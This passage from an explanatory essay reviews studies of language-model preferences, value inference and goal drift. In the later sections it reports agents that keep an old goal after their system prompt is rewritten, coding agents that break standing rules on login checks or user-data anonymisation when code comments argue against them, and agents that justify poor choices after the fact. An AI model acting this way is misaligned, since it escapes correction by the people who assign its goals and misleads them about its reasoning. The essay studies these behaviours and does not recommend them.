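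Some of this variation can't be a change in preferences. Two of the six traits were factual or nearly so, including which country has the higher life expectancy, and 31% of the comparisons on those traits also changed. A change in preferences also doesn't have to mean a change in values. The setting may only change which properties are salient, as in Dietrich and List's theory. That could explain why a country seems "cooler" in a video script than in a school essay. The explanation is harder to accept for comparisons between lives, because a life is worth as much in a Reddit post as in any other setting.

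Instability also matters when a model estimates a user's preferences. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether each of six models made judgements about flights, flats and hotels that fit a single utility function in dollars. If a model says that avoiding a stopover is worth $80 to a user, it should also rate a direct flight as highly as a one-stop flight that costs $80 less. The researchers found persistent inconsistencies, especially between answers to different types of question. Software that asked such a model for Ana's weights might therefore get one answer by asking for prices and another by asking for comparisons.

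### Whether models work for what they prefer

A model that prefers an outcome may still do nothing to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They first repeated the utility fitting with these newer models, using outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted functions predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, so this part of the earlier work replicated well.

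They then had the models write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The researchers paired an entry written for an outcome the model had ranked high with one written for an outcome it had ranked low. A panel of other models judged which entry was better without knowing the outcome tied to each. The researchers also compared prompts with and without an appeal for effort, prompts calling the model "world-class" or "skilled", and prompts with a harmful outcome or none. The table shows how often the first version in each comparison won, excluding ties.

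| Task | Preferred v. dispreferred outcome | Appeal for effort v. none | "World-class" v. "skilled" | Harmful outcome v. none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | 50.2% | 84.0% | 74.4% | 40.8% |
| Grant summary | 53.8% | 80.6% | 60.8% | 29.9% |
| Failure report | 52.7% | 80.7% | 55.1% | 46.9% |
| Translation | 47.9% | 61.8% | 54.4% | 44.4% |
| Average | 51.2% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 40.5% |

Zhou and Ackerman measured models' preferences and the quality of their work. The models wrote better entries when the prompt called for effort, and the judges noticed the difference. But attaching a preferred outcome did not reliably change the quality of any model's work on any task. Zhou and Ackerman concluded that the preferences had no incentive value in these tasks.

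The result has other possible explanations. The models may not have believed that a sponsor would pay, but they didn't ignore the sponsor entirely, since the harmful outcomes did lower quality. A conscientious translator might also do equally good work whichever charity benefits, and that wouldn't show that she didn't care about the charities. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Models' preferences may therefore affect what they recommend without giving them goals to work towards.

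### Inferring values from someone else's choices

An assistant may also have to work out what its user values. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who explain treatments thoroughly and who, by coincidence, all specialise in family medicine. An assistant that recognises that the patient values autonomy would recommend other doctors who explain things well, while one that noticed only the shared specialty would recommend more family doctors.

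The benchmark creates such coincidences deliberately. In the example choices, a user always prefers options that combine one value with one surface feature. For instance, the user might always choose a formal option that avoids harm over an informal one that serves justice. The test question swaps the styles, so the model must predict whether the user will choose the informal option that avoids harm or the formal one that serves justice. A model that always followed the value would score 1, one that always followed the surface feature would score 0, and random guessing would give 0.5.

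Nine models from the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3 families, released in 2024 and early 2025, averaged 0.30. All scored below chance, from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. More examples didn't help, since the average was 0.31 with five examples and 0.30 with forty. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25, possibly because their reasoning often mentioned the surface features. Telling them to follow the underlying value raised the average only to 0.33.

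This experiment tested how well models predict another person's preferences, so it provides little evidence about the models' own values. A model could score 0 and still be honest. Ashkinaze and colleagues also found that models could accurately match options to values once someone named the values. The models seem to have trouble working out which value explains a series of choices.

The low scores partly reflect the design of the test. Both rules fit every example, so the examples can't establish which one the user follows, and some people do care about style. The researchers accept that predicting the value-based choice isn't always reasonable. When people were asked to predict a user's choice, 91% answered as expected, but the researchers had told them what the user valued, so the result doesn't show how well people would infer a value for themselves. A good assistant might have asked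 the user what mattered, but the models could answer only "Option A" or "Option B". Even so, a score of 0.30 shows a definite lean towards surface features rather than uncertainty alone. Newer models may do better, so the figure shouldn't be taken to describe language models in general.

### Acting on a stated value

An agent that is told a value doesn't have to infer it, but still has to work out what the value requires. Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested web agents running on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's Operator, and found that the agents had more difficulty doing this than following a concrete preference. They analysed 427 completed runs, 220 with a value, 152 with a preference and 55 with neither. Agents given a preference mostly turned it into an operation on the page, such as setting a discount filter, while agents given a value more often began by interpreting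 it. For instance, one that had to respect tradition decided to look for family-owned cafés.

The agents didn't always act on their interpretations. Some stated this plan for finding a traditional café, then filtered for places with more than four stars and took the first result. Others chose a poor match and justified it afterwards, for example by calling organic milk innovative. Runs that matched the stated value took about 1.8 more steps on average than those that contradicted it, but this doesn't show that extra steps cause better choices.

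Discount labels and bestseller badges shortened the search. On tasks with a stated value, GPT-4o took an average of 5.9 steps without such promotions and 2.6 with them. Only six of the 14 tasks included promotions, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap. The effect remained, however, when the researchers controlled for task type.

The study measured the agents' actions and stated reasons. It also inferred values of frugality and conformity from what the agents did without guidance, but the evidence for those values is weaker. Unguided agents bought milk and headphones priced in the lowest 40%. But agents told to be frugal consistently bought the first headphones with a discount badge, even when comparable ones without a badge cost less. An agent that valued thrift would have compared the prices. These agents seem to have followed the badge, which often accompanies low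 prices, much as the models in the *Deep Value Benchmark* followed surface features.

Testing a model on conflicts between values reveals more about its priorities than testing one value at a time. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConflictScope, which takes a list of values and writes situations in which two of them conflict. For instance, a user might want help planning a dangerous solo climb, which sets harmlessness against respect for the user's autonomy. ConflictScope can give the tested model a multiple-choice question about the situation, or have another language model write a message from the user and then judge the free-text reply. Either method produces a ranking of the values.

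Liu and colleagues inferred models' priorities from their answers to multiple-choice questions and from their replies in open-ended conversations, and the two rankings differed. In the conversations, models gave less support to protective values such as harmlessness and more to personal ones such as autonomy. This resembles Watson's distinction between what a person judges best and what moves her to act, but it may simply arise because a multiple-choice question presents both sides of the conflict, while a user who asks for help may mention only one. A developer interested in how a model treats users should give more weight to the replies.

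Putting a detailed ranking of values in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, brought replies 14% closer to the intended ranking. An operator can therefore change a model's apparent priorities somewhat without retraining it. But a model that follows a written ranking may be obeying an instruction rather than applying its own values, and the replies alone don't show which.

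The choice of conflicts also affects the result. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) uses 12 pairs of values, such as power and universalism, from opposite sides of Schwartz's circle of human values. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but only if models' values are related to each other in the way Schwartz found people's to be.

### Keeping an assigned goal

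Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time. In *Technical Report* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues found goal drift in every model they tested, in tasks that could run to more than 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process).

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. An agent manages a fund with the goal of maximising profit, while messages from stakeholders press it to cut emissions instead. The researchers calculated drift at each step as

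0.5 − 0.5 × (money in profitable stocks − money in low-emission stocks) ÷ total money

Drift is the fraction of the money that doesn't follow the assigned goal, so 0 means all of it does. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o mini drifted, but GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B stayed at or very near 0.

The newer models did worse when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally kept drifting the same way. Versions that reasoned at length before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a simulated emergency department, where agents had to put insured patients first, almost all the models recovered, so the effect depends on the setting. The researchers ran each experiment only five or ten times.

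Respecting the order of authority among instructions and keeping a goal seem to be partly separate abilities. To test whether drift comes from confusion about whose instructions count, Menon and colleagues gave an agent one goal in its system prompt and the opposite goal in a user's message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often but still inherited drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the user, yet it resisted drift better in several other tests.

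In another test, an agent pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote its system prompt to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, because the agent departs from its current instructions. An assistant's commitment to a goal should end when the person who assigned the goal changes it, though continuing to pursue the old goal could also look like commitment.

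Zero drift doesn't demonstrate commitment either, because the goal stays in the system prompt and a model can reread it at each step without having retained it. The experiments measure whether behaviour matches an instruction, and commitment is an inference from that. A more direct test would let an agent choose between two equally good flights and begin planning around one, then cut the price of the other by €5 to see whether the agent switched.

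Learned values can also lead an agent to break its instructions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), Saebo, Gibson and colleagues had GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 write software in 12 steps under a standing rule. In one version, the rule favoured speed over security and told the agent to skip a repeated login check, while comments in the code argued for the check. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first but had broken the rule in every run by the ninth step. When the rule required the check and the comments argued for speed, it rarely broke the rule. Under similar pressure, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 also gave up a rule against anonymising users' data, but they kept a rule that required it. Grok Code Fast 1 did the reverse, breaking the rule that required anonymising when comments argued that the full data were more useful.

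Saebo and colleagues measured rule-breaking and inferred that GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 hold security and privacy more strongly than the competing values. The asymmetry in rule-breaking supports this if the comments on each side were equally persuasive. They may not have been, since one was a warning that auditors had found a serious breach of privacy law, while another was a complaint about a 150-millisecond delay. Such a warning also gives the agent new information. If the warning were true, the person who wrote the rule might well want the agent to stop following it.
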